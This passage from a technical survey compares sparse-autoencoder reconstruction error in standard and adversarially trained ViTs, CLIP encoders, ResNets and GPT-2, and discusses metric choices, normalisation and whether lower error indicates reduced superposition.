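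| Robust model | Source | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 4/255 | Closest standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Reznik and colleagues | 74.7% | 49.7% (AutoAttack) | ViT-B/16 with a different training recipe |
| ViT-S/16 | Singh and colleagues | 69.2% | 44.0% (AutoAttack) | Its own starting model |
| ViT-S/16, convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | 72.5% | 48.1% (AutoAttack) | Its own starting model |
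| ViT-B/16 | Awad and colleagues | 68.3% | 13.7% (20-step PGD) | Separately pre-trained ViT-B/16 |
| ViT-L/16 | Awad and colleagues | 72.4% | 12.6% (20-step PGD) | Separately pre-trained ViT-L/16 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The ARES figures come from 1,000 images, which gives a margin of about ±3 percentage points, while Singh and colleagues used 5,000 images and Awad and colleagues 50,000. Awad and colleagues also trained their models at ε = 2/255, and at that size their ViT-B/16 keeps 36.4% accuracy. Robust ViT-B models can differ widely even when trained at the same perturbation size, because the training recipe has a large effect. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) trained ViT-B for ten epochs at 4/255 and reached 28.8% under AutoAttack with a plain recipe and 34.6% with an improved one, both far below the ARES model.

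ARES also has a Swin-L with 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% under AutoAttack. Swin merges neighbouring patches as it goes deeper, so it has no single residual stream of constant width, and results from it would not transfer directly to a plain ViT.

None of the models in the table comes with a standard model that differs only in lacking adversarial training. Singh and colleagues come closest, because they start adversarial training from a public model already trained on ImageNet in the standard way. Their robust model starts from the public model's weights and uses the same data, but it trains for up to 300 further epochs with heavier image augmentation. A researcher could create a matched standard model by training the public model for the same further epochs, with the same augmentation and no attack, which takes less compute than the adversarial training. The match is worse for the ARES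 ViT-B/16, because Google pre-trained its widely used standard ViT-B/16 on the larger ImageNet-21k. Comparing those two models would mix the effect of robustness with the effect of different training data.

### CLIP pairs

Robust versions of CLIP are easier to match. CLIP, the image-and-text model, classifies an image by comparing the image's embedding (its final output vector) with the embeddings of the class names. Researchers make it robust by fine-tuning the image encoder. One method, TeCoA, trains on attacked images so that each still matches its correct class name. Another, FARE, needs no labels and minimises

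$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\|^2$$

where φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ is the original one. The loss keeps the embedding of the attacked image close to the original embedding of the clean image.

The original CLIP is the standard counterpart of a FARE model, so no second model has to be trained. A matched standard copy would train on the same loss with δ = 0, but φ starts equal to φ₀, so that loss is already zero and only weight decay would change the weights. A TeCoA model does need a second copy, fine-tuned on the same labelled images without attacks.

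FARE also changes CLIP's clean accuracy less than TeCoA does. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports average clean accuracies over 14 datasets of 62.0% for the original CLIP, 59.5% for FARE and 51.4% for TeCoA. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise found that TeCoA and two related text-guided methods lost more than 8% of clean accuracy on datasets outside their fine-tuning data. The two methods are similarly robust. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested one size of CLIP on 16 datasets and reports average accuracies under attack of 32.7% for FARE and 30.2% for TeCoA. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, the original CLIP's accuracy falls to 0.05% under AutoAttack at only 1/255.

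FARE and TeCoA weights are public for CLIP ViT-L/14. The original model scores 74.9% on clean ImageNet images and 0% under attack. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) extends FARE to the larger ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14. All these pairs of original and adversarially trained models use CLIP, which is not an ImageNet classifier, so a result from them may not hold for the models in the table.

### The same layer, tokens and images

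Both SAEs should be trained and tested on a single token type, from the same layer, with the same image preprocessing. The test images must not appear in either SAE's training data. Mixing CLS and patch tokens inflates explained variance, because the two types have different mean vectors and even a poor SAE can explain the variance this difference adds.

Layer 8 is at the same position in both models, but adversarial training may have shifted some of the processing to earlier or later layers. Comparing the models at several layers shows whether a difference found at one layer is general or whether the same processing has only moved to another layer.

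Both models cut an image into the same grid, so researchers can compare the two models' errors patch by patch. This removes the variation that comes from some images being harder than others. However, patches of the same image resemble each other, so 50,000 images with 196 patches each do not provide 9.8 million independent measurements. It is safer to average the differences within each image and then calculate the uncertainty across images.

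### High-norm tokens

In large ViTs, a few patch tokens have vectors many times longer than the rest. They tend to appear in plain background areas and to carry information about the whole image but little about their own patch. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, call them outlier tokens and identify them with a separate length threshold for each model: 60 for CLIP ViT-B/16, 100 for CLIP ViT-L/14 and 500 for the base size of DeiT3, a supervised ViT. Shifting the crop by a single patch can move these tokens elsewhere in the image.

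Ro and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs with k = 30 on patch tokens from 12 ViTs and measured the error on all patches and on the outliers alone. Four of the models show the pattern:

| Model | FVU, all | FVU, outliers | L0, all | L0, outliers | Cosine similarity, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.099 | 0.021 | 30.2 | 13.1 | 0.923 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.039 | 0.001 | 29.4 | 7.3 | 0.911 |
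| DINOv2-L | 0.115 | 0.001 | 30.4 | 15.3 | 0.917 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.215 | 0.101 | 32.3 | 10.2 | 0.900 |

The SAEs reconstruct outliers better than other patches while using fewer latents, probably because outliers resemble each other and a few latents can represent what they share.

A few outlier patches can heavily distort the overall fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Suppose an image has 192 ordinary patch vectors of length 1 and four outliers of length 10, with an average vector near zero. The ordinary patches contribute 192 to the total variance and the outliers contribute 400. If the SAE leaves 30% of the ordinary patches' variance unexplained and 0.1% of the outliers', the overall FVU is (57.6 + 0.4)/592, or about 0.10. If a second model had no outliers and its SAE reconstructed ordinary patches equally well, its FVU would be 0.30. The second SAE would look three times worse, although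 both perform equally well on the ordinary patches, which make up 98% of the first model's patches.

Something like this probably explains why, in the table, DINOv2-B has a third of the FVU of DINOv2-L but a slightly worse average cosine similarity, which counts every token equally.

Robust and standard models may well differ in their long tokens. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied massive activations, a few coordinates that are orders of magnitude larger than the others and so make the token's vector long. In several architectures, these appeared during ordinary training at about the time the model became harder to attack. When they set the four largest activations of a very small ViT to zero, the share of its predictions that an attack left unchanged fell from 39.8% to 21.9%. Zeroing four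 random activations lowered it only to 38.8%. In another small ViT, the massive activations were on the CLS token rather than the patches.

These networks became somewhat robust without adversarial training, so we cannot use the result to predict what happens in an adversarially trained ViT-B. It still justifies reporting the error separately for CLS, high-norm patches and ordinary patches, along with each group's share of tokens and of total variance. Each model needs its own threshold for high-norm patches, read from a histogram of its token norms. The patch-by-patch comparison is cleanest on patches that are ordinary in both models.

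### Measures of error

For N activation vectors with mean x̄, the three most common measures are

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2}, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}$$

Some papers also divide the mean squared error (MSE) by the number of coordinates, which makes it 768 times smaller for ViT-B/16.

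MSE depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose a model's activations have a variance of 4 and its SAE has an MSE of 0.8, so the FVU is 0.8/4 = 0.2. If every activation were half as long, an equally good SAE would make errors half as long. The MSE would fall to 0.2 and the variance to 1, but the FVU would still be 0.2. A ViT whose whole residual stream is half as long can compute exactly the same outputs, because each layer normalises the tokens before using them. A lower MSE for a robust model might therefore show only that its activations are shorter.

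Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length:

$$\cos(x, \hat{x}) = \frac{x \cdot \hat{x}}{\|x\|\,\|\hat{x}\|}$$

Cosine similarity can overstate how well an SAE reconstructs its inputs when all the input vectors share a large common part. Suppose that part has length 3, and the part that varies between tokens has length 1 and is at right angles to it. An SAE that always outputs the common part then has a cosine similarity of 0.95, but its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 1 because it explains none of the variation. Subtracting the mean input from both the input and its reconstruction before computing cosine similarity avoids this problem.

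These measures treat every part of the activation as equally important, whether or not the model uses it. A functional test puts the reconstruction back into the network in place of the original activation and lets the remaining layers run. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, measure how much of a language model's performance survives this, on a scale where 0 is the result with activations set to zero and 1 is the original result. With classification accuracy A, the same scale is

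$$\text{accuracy kept} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{SAE}} - A_{\mathrm{zero}}}{A_{\mathrm{original}} - A_{\mathrm{zero}}}$$

Suppose SAE reconstruction lowers a standard model's accuracy from 80% to 76% and a robust model's from 72% to 70%, and both score 0.1% with zeroed activations. The standard model keeps 95.0% of its accuracy and the robust model keeps 97.2%. The choice of layer also matters because, in a ViT that classifies from the CLS token, replacing the patch tokens after the last layer has no effect, so even a useless SAE would preserve 100% of the accuracy.

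### What normalisation removes

FVU removes the overall scale of the activations but still gives more weight to tokens with large activation norms and to high-variance coordinates. Normalising the activations can change this weighting, and the two common ways of normalising have different effects.

Per-token normalisation gives every vector the same length, which stops outliers from dominating. In the example with four outliers, the same relative errors would give an overall FVU of 0.29 instead of 0.10. Per-token normalisation does not equalise the variance of different coordinates, and a large coordinate can still dominate each vector.

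Per-dimension standardisation subtracts each coordinate's mean over the dataset and divides by its standard deviation. Every coordinate then counts equally, but a token with an unusually long activation vector usually still has a longer one than other tokens. If two coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, and an SAE reproduces the first perfectly and ignores the second, its FVU is 1/101, or about 0.01. After standardisation, the same reconstruction has an FVU of 0.5. Which value describes the reconstruction better depends on whether the model uses the small coordinate, which FVU does not measure.

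Both methods largely preserve the correlations between coordinates, so two models can still differ in how many directions account for most of their variance.

Per-token normalisation can change the size of a result considerably. In Elimadi's GPT-2 pair, the gap is 2.65% in the original units and about 12% after normalisation. Reporting the FVU both ways takes almost no extra work. If the robust model has the lower error in one version and the higher error in the other, the difference depends on the lengths of the token vectors and is weak evidence about how sparse the representation is.

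### One SAE for each model, and a curve for each SAE setting

Each model needs its own SAE. Both SAEs should have the same width and the same k, and should be trained on the same images in the same order for the same number of updates. But if a short search finds that the two models need different learning rates, using the best rate for each is fairer than using a shared rate that suits only one.

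Two SAEs of equal width can also differ in capacity. Dead latents are an obvious cause, and Brzozowski and Chung describe a less visible one. For each latent, they take the dot product of its encoder row and its decoder direction, which they call the alignment score. In SAEs trained on language models, some latents are well aligned while others form a separate group with scores near zero, and this second group tends to be uninterpretable. If one model's SAE has many more latents with scores near zero than the other's, the two dictionaries have different effective sizes.

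SAEs with different random seeds often learn different dictionaries from the same activations, so a comparison needs at least three seeds per model. The gap between the models should be clearly larger than the spread between seeds. SAE seeds do not capture variation between ViTs, though. Two standard ViTs trained with different seeds might differ in SAE error by as much as a standard and a robust one, and a researcher with only one pair could not tell. Training an SAE on a second standard ViT measures this variation directly. Awad and colleagues' seven ViTs allow an easier but rougher check. A difference with the same sign at all seven sizes is unlikely to be chance, although separate pre-training could still have caused it.

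Which model has the lower FVU may also depend on k. Plotting FVU against the measured L0 for several values of k shows whether the curves cross. The plot also shows how many latents each model needs to reach a given FVU, which is easier to interpret than a difference of a few hundredths in FVU. For example, if the standard model reaches an FVU of 0.2 at 48 latents per token and the robust model reaches it at 32, the robust model needs a third fewer latents.

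### Applying one model's SAE to the other

Training one SAE on the standard model and using it for both models measures how far the robust model's activations still fit the standard model's dictionary. It does not make the comparison fairer.

Exchanging SAEs between two ViTs trained from different random weights would produce a large error regardless of the effect of adversarial training, because the directions in their residual streams are unrelated. For example, the standard model's residual stream can be rotated without changing what the model computes. An SAE trained on the rotated copy would have the same error as one trained on the original, but the original's SAE would do very badly on the copy because its directions would no longer match.

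Applying a frozen SAE from one model to another makes sense when the second is a fine-tuned version of the first, as FARE is of the original CLIP. Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Taming CoT Obfuscation in VLMs* to follow a vision-language model through further training. They trained a Top-K SAE on the starting model and froze it, so that each latent stood for the same direction at every later checkpoint. A frozen SAE trained on CLIP could show which latents weaken or disappear in FARE. Its reconstruction error would indicate how far the activations have drifted from CLIP's, so a high error would not be evidence that FARE's activations are harder to reconstruct.

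### Checklist

- Name the starting weights, data and number of updates for both models, and state what does not match.
- Give clean accuracy for both, and the robust model's accuracy under AutoAttack at more than one perturbation size.
- Use the same layers, token type and held-out images, and compare patch by patch.
- Separate CLS, high-norm and ordinary patch tokens.
- Report FVU before and after per-token normalisation, and the accuracy kept when the reconstruction replaces the activation.
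- Train one SAE per model with at least three seeds, and report measured L0 and dead latents.
- Plot error against L0 for at least three values of k.
- Compare the gap with the one between two standard models, if a second one is available.

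## Measured reconstruction in standard and robust networks

Gorton and Lewis compared the reconstruction error of Top-K SAEs trained on standard and robust ImageNet convolutional networks, and Elimadi did the same for versions of GPT-2 Small. Both found lower error for the robust networks. No published study appears to have made this comparison for a PGD-trained ViT or a robust CLIP encoder, so expecting the same result for ViTs is an extrapolation.

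### ResNets trained on ImageNet

A ResNet processes an image in four stages. Each stage outputs a grid of positions with one activation vector per position, and later stages have coarser grids and longer vectors. An SAE can reconstruct these vectors one position at a time, much as it reconstructs the patch tokens of a ViT.

Gorton and Lewis used four ResNet18 models from a collection that Salman and colleagues released in 2020. One is a standard model, and the other three were adversarially trained against ℓ2 attacks of size 1, 3 and 5. Most robust ViTs are trained against ℓ∞ attacks, so comparing the sizes requires a conversion. A 224-by-224 image has 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1. An ℓ2 attack of size 5 spread evenly over these values would change each by about 0.013, or 3.3/255. Sizes 1 and 3 would give changes of 0.7/255 and 2/255. The strongest attack is therefore roughly as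 large as the 4/255 common for ViTs, although an ℓ2 attack can concentrate its changes on a few pixels. According to *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), Salman and colleagues trained for 90 epochs and used three PGD steps per batch for the robust models.

For each network, Gorton and Lewis trained Top-K SAEs on the output of each stage, with k = 8, 16 and 32 and eight times as many latents as channels (the coordinates of the activation vector). They used a batch size of 4,096 and a learning rate of 0.0005. Their auxiliary loss covered 512 dead latents and had a weight of 1, 32 times the usual value. At every k, the reconstruction error fell as the size of the training attack rose. They published the errors only as a graph, so the direction of the effect is much better documented than its size.

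The results for the three values of k are not independent, because they come from the same four networks. If adversarial training had no effect and each network's error were random, the four errors would fall in this order one time in 24. Gorton and Lewis do not mention repeating the SAE training with other seeds. They also do not include a standard network with the same clean accuracy as the robust ones, so lower accuracy could explain some of the drop.

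The paper reports reconstruction error as an MSE, but differences in scale should have little influence on it, because each network's activations were standardised with that network's own mean and standard deviation. The paper does not specify whether this was done separately for every channel or once for the whole layer. If it was done for every channel, the MSE per channel equals the FVU. If it was done for the whole layer, the MSE matches the FVU less closely, because part of the variance is then a fixed difference between channels, which the SAE can reproduce with its bias alone. A network with larger fixed differences would get a lower MSE without any better reconstruction of what varies from image to image.

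There is also a discrepancy about the networks themselves. Gorton and Lewis name ResNet18 throughout, but they give the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. Those are the widths of ResNet-50. The last stage of ResNet-18 has 512 channels, as Stevinson and colleagues also note, and the first has only 64. Salman and colleagues released robust versions of both. It matters which one Gorton and Lewis used, because k = 32 is a much looser limit in the narrower network:

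| Stage | Channels in ResNet-18 | k = 32 as a share | Channels in ResNet-50 | k = 32 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2_x | 64 | 50% | 256 | 12.5% |
| conv3_x | 128 | 25% | 512 | 6.3% |
| conv4_x | 256 | 12.5% | 1,024 | 3.1% |
| conv5_x | 512 | 6.3% | 2,048 | 1.6% |

With half as many active latents as channels, almost any reasonable dictionary reconstructs the vectors well, so a comparison at the first stage of ResNet-18 would provide little information about sparse structure, though later stages would still be informative. The mix-up over the architecture does not affect the ordering of the four networks as long as they all share the same one, but anyone repeating the experiment has to choose which to use.

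### Latent use in a CIFAR-10 ResNet

Another study of PGD-trained vision networks used SAEs without reporting their reconstruction error. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured how evenly an SAE spreads its activity over its latents. For each latent i they computed p_i, its share of the total activation over a whole dataset, and from these shares a number of "effective features":

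$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one of the four has 97% of the activation and the others 1% each, F is about 1.2.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered F by up to 50% in the early layers, left it about the same in the middle layers and raised it up to fourfold in the deep layers. The increase depended on the network's width and disappeared when the network had a quarter of the usual channels.

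F can rise while reconstruction error falls. Suppose one network has 100 equally common features, with only one active at a time. Its F is 100, and a perfect dictionary with k = 1 reconstructs its activations without error. Another network has ten features, with five active at a time. Its F is 10, but an SAE with k = 1 reconstructs its activations badly. So the fourfold increase in F does not contradict Gorton and Lewis's result, though it makes it harder to describe robust networks as simpler in general.

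The increase in F may be an artefact of the SAEs' L1 penalty. Bereska and colleagues set the penalty strength to 0.1 for every network and do not mention rescaling the activations. On longer activation vectors, a fixed penalty is weaker relative to the squared error, so more latents stay active. If adversarial training lengthened the vectors in the deep layers, that alone could have raised F. Top-K SAEs on standardised activations would avoid this problem, but nobody seems to have used them to compute F for robust vision networks.

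### A matched pair of language models

In the toy-model study *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) named applying SAEs to real models as the natural next step. Elimadi's later GPT-2 study has the most closely matched design so far. It provides no direct evidence about images because it uses text, but it controls for most of the factors that the ResNet comparison does not control for.

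Elimadi started both models from the public GPT-2 Small weights and trained each on the same billion tokens of web text, in the same order and for 1,908 updates. The standard model minimised the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The robust model minimised a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss under attack:

$$L = (1 - w)\,L_{\mathrm{clean}} + w\,L_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

Words cannot change by small amounts, so the attack perturbs the vectors that represent them at the model's input. In the main pair, w is 0.5 and ten steps of PGD can move each vector by up to 10% of the average vector length. After training, the attack raised the standard model's loss by 1.64 and the robust model's by 0.36. Both models still completed sentences with the right name, at 99.6% and 99.4% accuracy. The robust model was worse at giving an end year later than a stated start year, scoring 0.44 against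 the standard model's 0.67 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The SAEs take as input the residual stream entering the eighth block. They use BatchTopK with 12,288 latents and an average L0 of 32, and were trained on 300 million tokens that neither language model had seen in its extra training. Elimadi tested them on another 10 million tokens. Each SAE had at most one dead latent, so they had nearly the same number of live latents.

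| Measure | Standard | Robust | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE, mean of three SAE seeds | 1.1601 | 1.1293 | 2.65% |
| MSE with a fixed activation threshold, mean of three seeds | 1.1528 | 1.1260 | 2.3% |
| Loss on normalised activations, one seed | 0.0877 | 0.0768 | 12.4% |
| MSE with a fixed threshold, second pair of models | 1.089 | 1.077 | 1.1% |

Variation between SAE seeds cannot explain the gap in reconstruction error between the standard and robust models in the main pair. Across three seeds, the standard model's error ranges from 1.1579 to 1.1624, and the robust model's from 1.1284 to 1.1301. When Elimadi compared the errors on matching stretches of text for one seed, they differed by 0.0323, with an uncertainty of 0.0007.

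The second pair has the same design but was trained on FineWeb, another collection of web text. Its gap has the same sign but is less than half as large. Elimadi did not train a second standard model on the original text, so it is unclear how much two standard models would differ. A gap of one or two per cent is therefore weaker evidence than the close agreement between SAE seeds suggests.

### Why the gap is 2.65% on one scale and 12% on the other

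Before encoding, Elimadi rescales every token's vector to the same length, and after decoding the reconstruction returns to its original length. Let e_i be the mean squared error per coordinate for token i in the original units, and let m_i be the mean square of that token's coordinates. The two averages over N tokens are then

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i e_i, \qquad \text{normalised error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{e_i}{m_i}$$

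The normalised error is the share of a token's squared length that the SAE does not reconstruct, averaged over tokens. It is 8.8% for the standard model and 7.7% for the robust one. The MSE weights the same shares by each token's squared length.

The reductions could differ because the robust model's vectors are longer. If all tokens within a model had the same length, dividing the MSE by the normalised error would give their mean square, about 13.2 for the standard model and 14.7 for the robust one. The robust model's vectors would then be about 5% longer, so the same relative error would produce an MSE about 11% higher, offsetting most of a 12% improvement.

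The improvement could also be concentrated in tokens with short vectors. Suppose that nine tokens out of ten have a mean square of 10 and the tenth has a mean square of 1,000. If the standard model's SAE leaves unexplained 10% of each short token's mean square and 1% of the long token's, the MSE is 1.9 and the normalised error is 0.091. If the robust model's SAE reduces the unexplained share to 8.8% for the short tokens but does no better on the long one, the normalised error falls by 11.9%. The MSE falls by only 5.7%, about half as much, because of the single long token.

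Elimadi does not report the lengths of the tokens, so we cannot tell how much each cause contributes. Training noise is an unlikely cause. The losses at the end of training, 0.0877 and 0.0768, differ by 0.0109, and the normalised errors on held-out text differ by almost the same amount, 0.0112.

The larger figure seems the better measure of how well a few directions can rebuild an activation, because the SAE minimises the normalised error and the later layers of GPT-2, like those of a ViT, take normalised vectors as input. Someone who measured only the MSE on a ViT could easily miss this kind of effect.

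### Seven models instead of two

The main pair belongs to a set of seven models, all trained on the same text starting from the same weights. Six of them were trained adversarially, using three attack sizes and two values of w. The table orders the models from least to most robust. The MSE values are computed with the fixed threshold.

| Attack size | w | Loss increase under attack | MSE | Latents active in the name task | Decay exponent | Participation ratio |
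|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.642 | 1.1528 | 1,601 | 0.8074 | 3.815 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.655 | 1.1315 | 1,483 | 0.8177 | 3.689 |
| 7.5% | 0.2 | 0.556 | 1.1277 | 1,408 | 0.8213 | 3.695 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.495 | 1.1242 | 1,371 | 0.8239 | 3.681 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.494 | 1.1432 | 1,370 | 0.8267 | 3.782 |
| 7.5% | 0.5 | 0.413 | 1.1301 | 1,266 | 0.8325 | 3.732 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.362 | 1.1260 | 1,182 | 0.8376 | 3.716 |

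The SAEs for all six robust models have a lower reconstruction error than the SAE for the standard model, which is the best evidence in the study that the effect is real. But the error does not fall steadily with robustness. Elimadi describes the exceptions as small steps between models of similar robustness, which seems to understate them. At each attack size, the model with w = 0.5 is more robust than the one with w = 0.2, but its SAE has a higher error. The two models in the middle of the table are almost equally robust, yet their errors differ by 0.019, about 70% of the gap between the standard model and the most robust one.

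Some adversarial training lowers the reconstruction error, and a stronger attack lowers it further, but a larger share of adversarial loss raises it slightly. These errors are in original units, so differences in vector length may explain this pattern too. Normalised errors for all seven models would show whether they do, but Elimadi reports them only for the main pair.

The decay exponent comes from a measure called α-ReQ, which needs no SAE. Elimadi computed the covariance of the residual stream's coordinates and sorted its eigenvalues, which are the variances along the principal directions, from largest to smallest. They fall roughly as a power of their rank:

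$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-p}$$

The exponent p is the slope of a straight line fitted on logarithmic axes, leaving out the five largest eigenvalues and the smallest tenth. A larger p means the variance falls off faster, so fewer directions hold most of it. The table shows p for the layer that the SAEs read, where it rises at every step, from 0.8074 in the standard model to 0.8376 in the most robust one. Its average over all layers rises from 0.9230 to 0.9865. The change is small in practical terms. Between the 10th and the 100th direction, the variance falls by a factor of 6.4 in the standard model and 6.9 in the most robust one.

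Elimadi's point is that this trend cannot be an artefact of SAE training, which is correct. It does not show that the SAE error measures the same thing, since the exponent orders the seven models by robustness and the error does not. The error behaves more like the participation ratio, a different summary of the same eigenvalues:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

This equals 768 if all directions have the same variance and 1 if a single direction has all of it. In these models it is below 4, so a few directions dominate. Both this value and the MSE are higher for w = 0.5 than for w = 0.2 at every attack size. With only six robust models, that could be a coincidence, but it fits the suspicion that a few very large directions or tokens influence the MSE more than the sparse structure does.

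### Latents active in a task

The number of latents active in the name task falls with robustness. For one SAE seed of the main pair, it drops from 1,612 to 1,196 (26%), and it also drops for the other two seeds. Elimadi counted every latent that was active on one of the three names or on the last token in at least one prompt.

Both models' SAEs use 32 latents per token on average, so a smaller total could mean that different prompts activate the same latents more often. It could also mean that the robust model's SAE uses fewer than 32 on these tokens, which BatchTopK allows. The L0 on the names and the last token would distinguish these explanations, but Elimadi does not report it.

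Elimadi also estimated each latent's contribution to the choice of name by multiplying the change in its activation when the names are swapped by the gradient of the model's answer. In the standard model, 343 latents account for 90% of the total contribution, compared with 276 in the robust model. These are 21% and 23% of the active latents, so the contributions are no more concentrated in the robust model, which has fewer latents involved at every level. In the task with years, the number of active latents falls from 563 to 360, but some latents may be missing because the robust model is worse at that task.

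### Circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's internal connections that is enough to carry out a task. Its faithfulness is the share of the model's normal performance that remains when only those connections carry their normal signals. With k connections kept,

$$F(k) = \frac{Y_{\mathrm{circuit}} - Y_{\mathrm{corrupt}}}{Y_{\mathrm{clean}} - Y_{\mathrm{corrupt}}}$$

where Y is the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. (This F is unrelated to Bereska and colleagues' effective features.) The connections outside the circuit carry the signals they would have if the names in the prompt were swapped, and Y_corrupt is the result when all connections do so. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between its attention heads and MLPs. Elimadi ranked them with a gradient-based estimate of their importance and measured faithfulness for the top k:

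| Connections kept | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Robust model | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The circuits for both models first reach 85% with 1,000 connections. The robust model also reaches 90% with 1,000, while the standard model needs 4,000. At 95%, the standard model needs eight times as many connections as the robust model.

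These ratios are rough. Elimadi tested only a few circuit sizes, so the true ratio at 90% could be anywhere from about 2 to almost 8. The standard model is only one percentage point short of 90% at 2,000 connections. The robust model reaches 97% at 2,000 but drops to 92% at 4,000, and it stays above 95% only from 8,000. Using 8,000 as its circuit size makes the robust model's circuit half the size of the standard model's instead of an eighth. All the figures come from one set of 200 prompts.

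The finding that robust models need fewer connections than standard ones is well supported. All six robust models first reach 95% at 2,000 connections, and in the FineWeb pair the robust model needs 2,000 compared with 8,000 for the standard one.

Among the robust models, lower reconstruction error does not go with a smaller circuit. At each attack size, the model with w = 0.2 has lower SAE error than the model with w = 0.5, but it needs 2,000 connections rather than 1,000 to reach 90% faithfulness. The difference is only one step on Elimadi's grid, but it goes in the same direction at all three attack sizes. Adversarial training seems to change both error and circuit size, but not in a way that lets one reliably predict the other.

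### How close the evidence comes to vision transformers

Several studies come close to comparing SAE reconstruction error in standard and adversarially trained vision models. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* trained BatchTopK SAEs on standard and fine-tuned copies of ViT-B/16, but the fine-tuning used blur and noise, and the paper reports the similarity of the SAE codes, not their reconstruction error. Stevinson and colleagues ran adversarial attacks on ViTs but left the effect of adversarial training on feature directions to future work. Bereska and colleagues list ViTs among the models still to be tested.

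In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) aimed to keep CLIP accurate on unusual kinds of images after fine-tuning. They did not study adversarial attacks, so their results do not provide the missing comparison between standard and adversarially trained networks. They trained a Top-K SAE on the original CLIP's image embeddings, froze it and applied it to fine-tuned versions. Its FVU was 0.22 on the original model and 1.28 after ordinary fine-tuning, which is worse than predicting the average embedding. Because the SAE was frozen, the 1.28 measures how far the embeddings moved, not how hard they would be for a newly trained SAE to reconstruct.

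When Morelli and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between the old and new embeddings, the frozen SAE's FVU stayed at 0.23. FARE trains robust CLIP models with a similar loss, so an SAE trained on the original CLIP might still work on a FARE model when the images are clean.

Both direct comparisons differ from a robust ViT in some respects. The ResNets use the same data and roughly the same attack size. But a ResNet stage ends in a ReLU, so its activations are never negative and its channels are natural axes, whereas a ViT's residual stream takes both signs and has no special axes. GPT-2 Small has the same kind of residual stream as ViT-B/16, but it was adversarially trained only briefly, after its normal training had finished, and the attack changed vectors inside the network instead of pixels. The robust ViT-B/16 that Reznik and colleagues used had 300 epochs of adversarial training,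 which could have changed its activations far more.

Colin and colleagues' SAEs had an FVU of 0.29 on standard supervised ViTs. Reductions of the size seen in GPT-2 would lower this to 0.282 (a 2.65% reduction) or 0.255 (a 12% reduction). The larger change might be visible in a well-matched pair of standard and robust ViTs.

Public weights would also allow a more direct comparison with the ResNet result. Reznik and colleagues used a ResNet-101 adversarially trained with the same attack as their ViT-B/16. Training Top-K SAEs on both models and their standard versions would show whether the drop in error that Gorton and Lewis found appears in a ResNet and a ViT trained with this attack.

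## Whether lower error means fewer overlapping features

Gorton and Lewis read the lower reconstruction error of their robust ResNets as a sign that adversarial training reduces superposition. They give three reasons why superposition should raise an SAE's error at a fixed k. First, for a given network size, more superposition means more features in total, and the SAE has to model them all. Second, more features will be active on any one image. Third, when feature directions are crowded, the SAE sometimes has to treat one strong feature as several others or leave out weak features. They write that they have no other hypothesis for the lower error, and that theirs deserves credit for predicting a surprising result even if someone later finds another explanation.

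That credit is fair, but all three reasons explain how superposition affects error. Inferring less superposition from a lower error also requires ruling out other causes, such as a change in the scale or spread of the activations. The reasons also hold only under certain conditions.

### When superposition raises the error

The total number of features affects the error only if the dictionary is too small to hold them. For a layer with 512 channels, an SAE with eight times as many latents has 4,096. If the standard network has 4,000 features in that layer and the robust one has 3,000, both sets fit, and the extra thousand need not raise the error. If the numbers are 10,000 and 5,000, both SAEs leave features out, and the standard network's SAE leaves out more. Wider dictionaries would distinguish these cases, because an error gap caused by missing latents should shrink as the dictionary grows.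 Gorton and Lewis used only the eightfold width, and Elimadi's GPT-2 comparison used only 12,288 latents.

A network with more features does not always have more of them active at once. The average number active is the total multiplied by how often each feature is active, so doubling the total changes nothing if each feature is active half as often. A network with superposition can even have fewer active features than one without it. Suppose one network gives each of 20 features its own dimension, and every feature is present in every input, so all 20 are always active. Another network stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, and each is present in 10% of inputs. Ten are active on average, so an SAE limited to ten active latents could do better on the second network, even though that network has five times as many features per dimension.

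The argument is more plausible for a standard and a robust ResNet because they process the same images. If the robust network only ignored some features, fewer would be active at a time, but if it replaced rare features with common ones, it could have fewer features in total and more active at a time.

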